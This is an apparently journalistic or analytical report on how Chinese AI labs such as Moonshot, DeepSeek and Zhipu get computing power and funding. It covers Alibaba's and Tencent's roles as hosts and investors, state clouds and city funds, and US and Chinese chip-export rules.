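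Alibaba's denial and the rest of the report could both be true. The H200 and the H800, which Alibaba bought before the American rules tightened, both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so a source could easily have confused them. The location of the chips is also unclear. The Next Web points out that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips from foreign owners abroad and then leased the computing time to customers in China. If Alibaba did that here, a third company has physical custody of Moonshot's weights, and Alibaba might control only the contract.

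Twenty thousand Hopper chips is ten times the roughly 2,000 that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. At the same assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, they would cost $350 million a year, more than Moonshot's annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June. The 2024 credits would cover little more than a year of that cost.

Moonshot can afford the bill, though, because it raised about $7.4 billion between December and July. It no longer needs Alibaba's money as it did in 2024, but it can't easily buy another 20,000 good processors elsewhere that are ready to use and on one network. Its new investors have therefore reduced Alibaba's power as a shareholder much more than as a cloud provider.

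Bloomberg also reported that Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud. This fits the 2024 deal and the strategy described in Alibaba's 2026 annual report, which says that Alibaba may start with a minority stake, follow it with business cooperation and later buy more or all of the company. But this expectation doesn't necessarily mean the companies must use only Alibaba's cloud. MiniMax still buys computing from other clouds, and Moonshot seems to as well.

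### A host whose customer beats its own models

According to Bloomberg's sources, Kimi overtook Alibaba's Qwen models on important measures of performance even though the two teams had access to similar training resources, and this disappointed some Alibaba employees. Alibaba was renting scarce chips to Moonshot, which used at least some of them to develop Kimi.

Alibaba says in its 2026 annual report that it will keep investing in its own models, such as Qwen, "to maintain technological leadership", and it wants to sell everything from chips to finished AI applications. Reuters reported in August that Alibaba, like Moonshot, was asking large users of its newest open model for a share of their revenue.

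Still, Alibaba makes money when Moonshot does well. At July's valuation, a 20% stake was worth about $7 billion, almost nine times what Alibaba paid in 2024. Alibaba also earns rent on the chips, and its cloud income probably matters more to it than the Qwen team's pride. The cloud business brought in $22.9 billion in Alibaba's last financial year, and by the end of that year its sales to outside customers were growing by 40% a year.

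Alibaba is not known to have slowed Moonshot's work, examined its unreleased models or told it what to research. Bloomberg's sources were willing to discuss a confidential chip deal and hurt feelings inside Alibaba, but Reuters' account of what they said includes no complaint of interference. K3 is also some evidence of restraint, because Alibaba could have refused to renew the agreement or given the chips to its own team if it had wanted to stop Moonshot from overtaking Qwen.

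There is reasonably good evidence that Alibaba doesn't direct Moonshot's research, since a lab under its direction would be unlikely to have spent two years building a rival to Qwen. The evidence that Alibaba doesn't throttle Moonshot's computing supply is weaker, because outsiders can't distinguish throttling from an ordinary shortage. China Money Network reported that demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity. If Alibaba had spare processors at the time and gave them to Qwen instead, Moonshot would have faced the same delays as if Alibaba had none to spare.

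The absence of public reports means very little, because someone who copied a checkpoint from a disk or studied how Moonshot arranged its training runs would have every reason to keep quiet, and Moonshot might never find out. Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts to train on Claude's answers. If that's true, some people at Alibaba are willing to take from a rival without permission. But sending questions to a public service is very different from breaking into a paying customer's files, which nobody has accused Alibaba of doing.

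Alibaba also had little to gain by interfering. Moonshot publishes its weights, so anyone at Alibaba who wanted K3 only had to wait for the release. Even if Alibaba were willing to interfere with a customer's models for an enormous gain, it would have left Moonshot alone in 2026. Its behavior so far is good evidence that it won't sacrifice a valuable customer over benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if Moonshot had an unreleased model that was rapidly improving itself.

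### Serving Kimi on American clouds

Moonshot doesn't depend on Alibaba to get its released models to users. American cloud companies offered Kimi models well before K3. Amazon added Kimi K2.5 to Bedrock, its service for renting access to models, in February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). Microsoft hosts and manages Kimi-K2.7-Code itself, according to the model's entry in Microsoft's catalog, *Kimi-K2.7-Code*.

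In August Moonshot was trying to get a larger cut of this business. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 and wanted up to 30% of the resulting revenue (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, Jerusalem Post). The sources said that the talks were at an early stage and might come to nothing. The two sides had not yet agreed on how to divide the revenue, who could access data or how to check how many tokens customers used. Moonshot didn't respond to Reuters, and the three American companies declined to comment.

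No agreement with any of the three had become public by early December. Reuters' sources said Moonshot had signed similar deals with some smaller cloud companies. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, confirmed that it had such a deal.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's customers could use K3 anyway by the end of July, because Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other businesses, was offering it through Microsoft's platform. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* labels this a non-Microsoft product and warns that customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems. The questions and answers go to Fireworks, so Alibaba can't read them or switch the service off.

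Few companies can run K3 on their own. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill about 70 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot therefore wants large hosts, and it can ask them for money because so few others can run the model, even though the weights are free to download. In *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), the state-owned Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as arguing that a share of the revenue would turn American clouds into stable partners.

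Moonshot's alternatives to Chinese hosts may not be very stable, because the US government could block them. American officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put the company on a trade blacklist, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

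Even a successful deal for Microsoft to sell access to K3 would help only with models that Moonshot has already released, because it wouldn't give Moonshot any processors for training. If Alibaba cut Moonshot off, Fireworks' customers and anyone else with a copy of K3 could keep using it. But work on K3's successor would stop on Alibaba's machines, and Moonshot would have to resume from its last checkpoint on whatever other processors it could find.

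Alibaba could also copy Moonshot's next model before it was finished. In a fast takeoff, a lab would probably use its best model for its own research long before publishing it, if it published it at all. Open weights protect Moonshot's customers from its host, but they would do little to protect Moonshot during a takeoff, when the host's powers would matter most.

### Tencent and Baidu

WireScreen found that Tencent holds stakes, directly or through investment vehicles, in all five of the leading Chinese labs it studied, including Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek. Alibaba has stakes in three of the five.

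Tencent invested in Moonshot after Alibaba did. The Information's *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China's OpenAI* cited a person involved who said Tencent was in talks in 2024 to invest at a $3 billion valuation. By December 2025 LatePost was describing it as an existing shareholder. The size of its stake isn't public, but it's probably much smaller than Alibaba's. Even if Tencent had bought every share in the $300 million round of mid-2024, it would have owned 9% of Moonshot, and later rounds would have cut that to under 6%. Its purchases in the December and February rounds would have added something to this.

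Tencent's small stakes in many labs give it information and some influence, but hardly any power to give orders. WireScreen reports that DeepSeek, for example, structured its June funding round so that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept the votes. Investors were evidently willing to pay for a share of DeepSeek's profits without getting control.

Much less is public about Tencent's role in hosting the labs than about Alibaba's. Tencent runs a large cloud business, and The Information reported that backing from cloud owners such as Tencent helped some labs pull ahead. But no report of its investments gives a number of chips, an amount of cloud credits or an annual bill comparable to the figures for Alibaba. Tencent may host much of the labs' training, or it may mostly serve their finished models. Its shareholdings don't show which, because a lab can take money from one company and rent computers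 from another.

On present evidence, Baidu has little influence over any AI lab but its own. It trains its Ernie models on its own cloud and designs its own Kunlun processors. It is not among the reported investors in any of Moonshot's funding rounds, and WireScreen's account of how big technology companies finance their challengers names Tencent and Alibaba. Some independent labs may rent machines from Baidu, but there is no documented contract on the scale of Moonshot's or MiniMax's with Alibaba.

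## State-owned clouds, city computing centers and state investors

The Chinese state can host a lab's computing, own shares in the lab or buy its products. As the host, it could copy the lab's model weights or cut off its computing power. As a shareholder, it gets votes and information if the terms of the investment allow. As a customer, it can ask for the products it wants and switch to another supplier if it doesn't get them. Press reports often call a lab "state-backed" without distinguishing these roles, even though a lab can take a lot of state money and still train its models on Alibaba's machines.

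In late 2026 the state matters much more to the leading labs as an investor than as a host.

### The telecom clouds

The central government owns China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, so it can give them instructions without relying on any data or security law. The Communist Party also chooses their top executives.

Chinese officials measure computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. A thousand of Nvidia's Hopper chips provide about one EFLOPS. In their 2024 results, China Telecom reported 35 EFLOPS of AI computing, China Mobile 29 and China Unicom 17. Together, that is the capacity of about 81,000 Hopper chips, four times the cluster that Moonshot reportedly uses at Alibaba. But the telecom companies have many types of chips spread across many sites, so no lab could use them all for one training run.

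The telecom clouds serve frontier models. All three began offering DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, within weeks of its release. Because R1's weights were public, hosting it gave them no access to the models DeepSeek was still developing.

There is much less evidence that the labs train models on telecom clouds. China Telecom has trained its own large models on Chinese chips, so its clusters can handle the work. But no public contract shows Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun or DeepSeek training a main model on a telecom cloud, and no bill comparable to MiniMax's at Alibaba Cloud has become public. Some labs may rent from the telecom companies without disclosing it. Zhipu, for example, doesn't name its suppliers.

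### City computing centers and the national network

Many Chinese cities have built data centers for AI, which they call intelligent computing centers. Typically the city provides land and money, a city-owned company owns the center, and a supplier such as Huawei installs the machines and helps run them.

The early city computing centers were tiny by the standards of a frontier lab. Wuhan's opened in 2021 with a tenth of an EFLOPS, equivalent to about 100 Hopper chips. Moonshot's reported cluster is 200 times as large. Newer centers are much bigger, but many had trouble finding users. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese data centers were running at 20% to 30% of capacity, according to industry sources, and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus. Growing demand for AI may have filled some of that capacity since.

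Computing centers can sit idle during a chip shortage because labs want large clusters of recent Nvidia chips, while many cities built small clusters of other chips. A rule against foreign chips in state-funded data centers worsens this mismatch. The price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of DeepSeek's latest funding round. That is more than five times the price in most countries, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

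National totals don't show how much computing capacity belongs to the state. By June 2025 China had 782 EFLOPS of AI computing and about a quarter of the world's computing capacity of all kinds. Epoch AI puts China's share of AI computing at 10%, which is probably a better guide to what labs can use because it covers only capacity added since 2022.

The central government has been trying to connect the country's computing centers. In 2022 it launched a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", under which it chose eight regions as computing hubs. Several are in the interior, where land and electricity are cheap, and fast links are supposed to let users on the coast send their work there.

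This works well for inference, because users hardly notice a delay of a few hundredths of a second. It works much less well for training a large model, because the processors have to exchange data constantly. A signal takes about five thousandths of a second to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, roughly a thousand times as long as crossing a data center. Engineers can make distant sites exchange corrections less often, but this makes training harder to run well. Ten linked centers with 2,000 chips each are therefore a poor substitute for one center with 20,000.

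If the network worked well, it would give the state a new power, because whoever assigned jobs to the centers could see which labs were asking for computing and give a favored lab priority. For now, a lab that wants to train a frontier model has little reason to use the network.

### Computing vouchers

Several cities pay part of AI companies' computing bills with vouchers. A company applies to the city, rents processors from an approved center, and claims back a percentage of the bill up to a limit. The city can use the vouchers to send customers to centers it owns, some of which would otherwise be idle.

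City computing subsidies are small compared with what a frontier lab spends. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million at the time) of computing vouchers for all companies in the city. MiniMax alone paid Alibaba Cloud nearly that much in the first half of 2026. Shenzhen's plan limited each company to 10 million yuan, enough for a little over three days of MiniMax's spending at Alibaba.

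Vouchers can keep a young startup in business or persuade it to move, but a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing wouldn't change its research to keep receiving them.

### City money in StepFun and Zhipu

State investors are hard for any Chinese technology company to avoid. They supplied more than 90% of the money committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data company Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The money comes from national funds, local funds and state enterprises, and some of it passes through private fund managers. A state shareholder is therefore weak evidence that the state has any particular plan for a lab.

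StepFun has especially close ties to its home city, Shanghai. When it raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in January 2026, the new investors included a Shanghai state fund, the investment companies of the city's Pudong and Xuhui districts, and state investors from Wuxi and Xiamen, according to KrASIA's *China's investors double down on AI frontrunners*. A round of nearly $2.5 billion in May brought in the Hong Kong government's investment company, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). Neither article gives the size of each stake or mentions any board seats or vetoes for the state investors.

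Like Moonshot, StepFun had a parent company in the Cayman Islands. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that StepFun had decided to move its ownership to mainland China because so much of its money came from the state (The Standard, *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*). The move puts StepFun's shares more firmly under Chinese law.

It is harder to tell whether Shanghai has influenced what StepFun builds. *StepFun Secures Record 5-Billion-Yuan Funding, Appoints New Chairman* (Zhu, 2026) links the January investment to Shanghai's "AI + Terminal" strategy of putting advanced AI into phones and cars. StepFun describes its own strategy in the same words, but it also has commercial reasons to choose it. The company works closely with the carmaker Geely (Lv, 2026, *Chinese AI Firm Stepfun Raises USD719 Mln for Model Development*), and phone and car companies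 pay for models that suit their products. Shanghai may have shaped StepFun's plans, or it may have invested because it already liked them.

Cities compete to attract AI labs by investing in them, as Zhipu's funding shows. Over about three weeks in March 2025, Zhipu announced a round of more than 1 billion yuan with two Hangzhou state funds among the investors, 500 million yuan from a company owned by the city of Zhuhai, and 300 million from Chengdu's high-tech zone. In July, two Shanghai state investors committed another 1 billion. Zhipu is based in Beijing, far from all four cities, and each wanted it to do business locally. Investors valued Zhipu at roughly 24 billion yuan before its listing, so 1 billion yuan bought only about 4% of the company.

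Zhipu has so many local governments as shareholders that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Together they could help outvote its founders, but in practice the central leadership would have to coordinate them.

Zhipu also sells to public bodies and has, for example, developed models that help cities monitor bus traffic. Because Zhipu usually installs its models on the customer's own machines, a government office may hold a working copy that Zhipu can't easily take back. Buying a finished model doesn't let the office choose what Zhipu trains next, but a company that sells a lot to governments will naturally build what they want.

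State funds couldn't outvote Yan Junjie on most matters at MiniMax, even if they bought every share that the founders and Alibaba don't own. The size of any state holding in Moonshot is unknown.

### The central state's money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. State investors supplied only 2% of its first round, which closed in June. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor, putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own money out of roughly 50 billion, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Before the round closed, many people had expected the Big Fund, a central state fund for the chip industry, to lead it.

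State investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in October, according to 智东西. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that most of the investors put their money into a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the partnership, from which the main state investors' stakes in DeepSeek can be estimated.

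| Investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate amount (billion yuan) | Stake in DeepSeek from this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.7% | 8 | 1.3% |
| Citic Securities | 7.7% | 8 | 1.3% |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.8% | 5 | 0.8% |
| China Telecom | 2.9% | 3 | 0.5% |
| Two funds linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.9% | 2 | 0.3% |
| National AI fund | none | 1 | 0.2% |

These holdings and the shares that the national AI fund bought in June total a little under 5% of DeepSeek. State banks and other state companies hold small additional stakes through other funds.

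The investors in the partnership have almost no power over DeepSeek. In a Chinese limited partnership, the limited partners put in money and share the profits, while the managing partner makes the decisions. The managing partner is a company 99% owned by Liang, so he decides how the partnership votes. He also holds about 67.4% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is just over the two-thirds he would need to change the company's charter without anyone else's support.

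State investors didn't get better terms by asking. At least one stayed out of the second round because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure, 杨 reported. Other investors sought concessions through their fund managers and were told there was essentially nothing to negotiate. Investors also received little information about DeepSeek. They were paying a high price without gaining the influence over a lab that state money may normally buy.

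In DeepSeek's first funding round, every outside investor except the national AI fund had to give up its voting rights and agree not to sell for five years, unless DeepSeek listed sooner. The fund bought its shares directly and held 0.28% of the company in July, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

It probably did the same in October. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.57% of the partnership, so the partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion yuan. That is 1 billion yuan less than the whole round, and the national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan.

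The fund owns less than half a percent of DeepSeek, too little to decide a vote. But Chinese company law lets a direct shareholder read the board's resolutions, the minutes of shareholder meetings and the accounts. The central state may therefore have limited access to information about DeepSeek that Tencent, with a much larger investment, doesn't have.

Like Alibaba, China Mobile and China Telecom now both run clouds and own shares in a lab. 杨 reports that DeepSeek wanted investors it could work with, so it may eventually rent computing from them. No such deal is public, and DeepSeek seems to be moving toward owning its machines instead. It doubled the size of the round partly because Nvidia chips were getting more expensive. At 19 million yuan per server, 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 44,000 B300 chips, if DeepSeek could find that many and spent the money on nothing else. State investors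 are helping to pay for machines that would let DeepSeek operate without renting from a cloud provider, state-owned or private.

### What state shareholders get for their money

Some people worry that state investment gives the government influence over a lab's direction. Others think rival cities buy small stakes to attract jobs and tax revenue, and have little interest in how a model works. Research on government guidance funds, which local and central authorities set up to draw private money into industries they favor, gives some support to both views.

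A typical local fund works like this:

1. The city puts public money into a fund and looks for other investors to add theirs.
2. A professional manager, sometimes a private firm, chooses the companies.
3. In return, the city requires the fund to bring a certain amount of investment to the area, often more than the city put in.
4. A startup that wants the money opens a local subsidiary or moves its headquarters there.

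The condition in the third step is about location, which the city can easily check. City officials can confirm that a lab has opened an office with 200 employees, but few could judge whether the lab should train a larger model or spend more on reinforcement learning.

The practice became so common that the central government tried to restrain it. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments not to set up investment funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and encouraged them to relax their local investment requirements. This suggests the funds weren't carrying out a single national plan. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu two months later, so the rule didn't end the competition.

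The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared government and private venture capital funds in China and found that government funds were more spread out geographically. Private funds often invested in a company after a government fund had, especially when the government investor was from the company's hometown. This fits with cities supporting local firms, and it suggests that a city's investment can also help a startup attract private money.

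The best evidence for interference comes from a field experiment by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu. They asked Chinese fund managers to rate profiles of possible investors, and randomly varied the investors' characteristics, including government ties. The managers had reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their answers to match them with real investors. On average, the managers disliked investors with government ties, and those at the best-performing firms disliked them most. Political interference in decisions seemed to be the main reason.

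Government investors interfere, or at least the people who know them well expect them to. But the managers were talking about investment decisions, not AI research. The result also suggests that successful companies will take state money on their own terms when they can, as DeepSeek did. A weaker lab with fewer offers has to accept more conditions.

StepFun may be in that position. On November 24, 2026, China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party chief, who had made AI central to the city's economic plans. StepFun and Infinigence, a company that supplies computing power to AI developers, then suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong, according to *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter. The same Shanghai state investor had supported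 both companies. Securities regulators were reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of a $2.2 billion city fund. Reuters had not established any wrongdoing by the companies.

One of Reuters' sources said that nearly every AI company in Shanghai had sought the party chief's support, for example to meet investors. A startup that needs such introductions has reason to please the city's leaders whether or not they own shares in it. His fall then delayed StepFun's access to new money, although no state shareholder is known to have voted against the listing. Two of the sources said some of the delays would probably ease when Shanghai gets a new party chief. StepFun will then need to win that person's support too.

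## How American and Chinese chip rules decide who has computing power

A Chinese company can legally get advanced Nvidia chips only if the US Commerce Department licenses the export and Beijing allows the import. Both governments decide company by company, so even a rich lab can't simply buy a large cluster. It needs both approvals, a cloud host that already has them, or a way around the rules.

### The American limits

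The American rules sort chips mainly by a score, "total processing performance". This is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H200 has the same score but larger and faster memory. The table lists the main limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, has set since 2022. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with neighboring chips, in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

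| Date | Limit that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A score of 4,800 combined with a link speed of 600 GB/s | Stops the A100 and H100; Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, with links of 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | A score of 4,800 alone, or a lower score on a small chip | Stops the A800 and H800; Nvidia designs the H20, with a score of 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Memory or link speeds as high as the H20's | Stops the H20 until July |
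| January 2026 | A score under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 GB/s | Makes licenses possible for the H200 |
| November 2026 | A combined score of 12 million at a foreign data center | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad |

Nvidia answered each of the first two rules with a chip that fell just within the limits. The A800 and H800 did AI calculations as fast as the chips they replaced, but their links to other chips were slower, which engineers can partly make up for with careful programming. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link speed test, and this ended sales of both chips to China. The Hopper clusters that Alibaba and others had already bought then became hard to replace.

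The H20's performance score is only 15% of the H100's, so it is a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 GB/s. This makes it good at inference, when a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. In April 2025 the US government began requiring Nvidia to have a license to sell the H20 in China. It reversed its position in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

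President Donald Trump said late in 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS had normally refused such licenses and now considers them case by case. It seems to have set its performance limit just above AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, far over the limit.

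An exporter can ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States before export. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff on them.

Other conditions affect the labs directly. The buyer has to screen out remote users whom American rules prohibit, and it has to manage and limit its customers' use of the chips for training and inference. The exporter has to give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places. If Alibaba buys licensed H200s and rents them to a lab, American officials are supposed to know the lab's name before the chips leave the United States.

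The American license therefore gives a Chinese cloud company a legal reason to find out who its customers are and what they do, and a commercial reason to refuse some of them. The screening may be loose in practice, because American officials can't easily check what happens inside a Chinese data center. But a company caught screening loosely could lose the chance to buy more chips.

### Zhipu on the Entity List

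Zhipu is the only leading independent lab named in the American rules. In January 2025 BIS put it and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List. Suppliers need a license to sell controlled goods to organizations on this list. BIS said Zhipu's research was helping to modernize China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no basis in fact.

A supplier already needed a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company in China, so Zhipu's listing extended that requirement only to lesser goods, such as ordinary servers and software that contain controlled American technology. The listing didn't stop Zhipu from renting computing from another company.

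The January 2026 rule partly closed that gap. Its example of prohibited users is those covered by the part of the regulations that includes the Entity List, so a Chinese cloud company would break its promises if it let Zhipu use licensed H200s without permission. Cloud companies made no such promise about chips they bought before the rules tightened. Zhipu therefore has a stronger reason than Moonshot or MiniMax to use old Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascend chips.

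Zhipu went public in Hong Kong a year after BIS blacklisted it, and it has so far kept releasing competitive models. Blacklisting is evidently a handicap a lab can survive, at least while other labs in China are short of chips too.

### Beijing's guidance and approvals

Beijing's rules are harder to describe because officials have published few of them. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources at the companies that received the instructions.

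Chinese pressure against buying Nvidia's chips began soon after the United States allowed H20 sales to China again. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door. Officials then asked large companies to justify their H20 orders. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, although it had American permission to sell more.

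Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centers with any state funding had to use Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

This rule makes state-funded data centers less useful to the labs, most of which prefer Nvidia. A lab that wants recent Nvidia chips in China has to look to private companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. To support its chip industry, the state has given up some chances to have the labs' weights on its own machines, which suggests that physical custody of frontier models is not its main aim.

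In late January 2026, Beijing relented for some buyers, reportedly allowing Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. Reuters also reported a conditional approval for DeepSeek, which matters because it is an independent lab.

Beijing's reluctance has an economic explanation. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If companies could buy as many H200s as they liked, they would order fewer chips from Huawei, but if they could buy none, their models would fall further behind. The approvals look like a compromise between the two.

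### How many chips arrived

Far fewer chips reached China than either government approved. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had American licenses but deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under Chinese import licenses in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

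James adds that most of each company's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to meet because the January rule offers case-by-case review only for chips going to China or Macau, and BIS still normally refuses licenses for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. Sending the chips to Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under American export rules.

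The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the publication of chip export license records on November 19 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than 879,000. The committee highlighted four Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, and the Pentagon lists all four as linked to China's military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

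Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that is:

2,400,000,000 / 25,000 = 96,000

So about 100,000 chips arrived, or somewhat fewer if the sum includes other equipment. That is around a ninth of what BIS approved and a quarter of what Beijing reportedly approved in January. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

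Chinese labs can't plan training runs around American export permissions that may disappear within a year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. But many in Congress wanted fewer sales. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licenses for certain chips, despite opposition in the White House, Roll Call (2026) reported.

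Moonshot reportedly uses 20,000 chips at Alibaba, which denied in July that they were H200s. Hardly any licensed H200s had reached China by then, so if Moonshot's chips were in China and legal, they were probably older Hopper chips.

### Must a small lab go through an approved host?

If both governments favor large companies, a small lab's legal route to recent chips looks like this:

1. BIS licenses a number of chips for a named buyer, usually a big technology company.
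2. Beijing decides how many of them the buyer may import.
3. The buyer installs them, uses some for its own models and rents out others.
4. The lab rents what is left, if it passes the American screening and can pay.

Beijing helps choose the labs' hosts by deciding which companies may import chips. It can also reward or punish a host by granting or withholding its next approval. If officials wanted a lab to have less computing power but didn't want to give it an order, they could let its host know that future imports depended on cooperation, and the host could blame the delay on a shortage. However, the known conditions on H200 imports concern where the chips go, and no report mentions any condition on which labs may rent them.

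This argument correctly describes the legal route, but most labs have other ways to get chips. DeepSeek had thousands of Nvidia chips from High-Flyer before any of these rules existed, and its own H200 approval would let it do without a host. MiniMax rents from several companies and raised money in July partly to invest in new-generation processors. Alibaba's oldest Hopper clusters don't fit the argument well either, because Alibaba became an important host by having the money and foresight to order chips before October 2023. The rules made those chips scarce only later.

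Smuggling is probably the largest exception. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China (cited in Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If that's right, more chips have arrived through smuggling than under the H200 licenses.

Stan describes one such case, based on financing documents that Bloomberg obtained. They show that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Selling these chips to China requires a license from BIS, and Bloomberg couldn't determine whether anyone had one. The servers are in Qingyang, a national computing hub, and belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin used a 200 million yuan bank loan to help buy them from a company that mainly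 sells liquor.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and took no part in the financing. After Bloomberg asked about the deal, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records. That change is suspicious, but it would also make sense if someone had used Moonshot's name without permission to get a loan.

If the deal was real, Moonshot was willing to pay about 4.5 times the American price to rent from a drone distributor without a cloud business. The distributor has no models of its own and can't tell Moonshot what to research, but it might be an unreliable host. It pledged both the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security for its bank loan, so if it failed to repay, Moonshot could lose its computing power in a dispute unrelated to AI.

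The deal was also small. Thirty-two servers hold 256 chips, each perhaps two or three times as fast as a Hopper chip in training. Together they would add about 3% to a cluster of 20,000 Hopper chips. A lab could use them for experiments or to serve some of its users, but it would need dozens of such deals to replace Alibaba. Chips scattered among many owners are also hard to use for a single training run.

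Gray-market chips give Beijing another kind of leverage. Chinese officials can punish a lab that uses hardware imported without their approval whenever they choose to enforce the rule. They seem to tolerate much of this trade for now, but a lab that relies on their tolerance has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even though it has avoided the hosts they approved.

The rules push labs toward large approved hosts but don't force them to use only those. The push is strongest for labs that need tens of thousands of chips on one network, as a lab trying to take the lead in AI would.

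### Computing abroad

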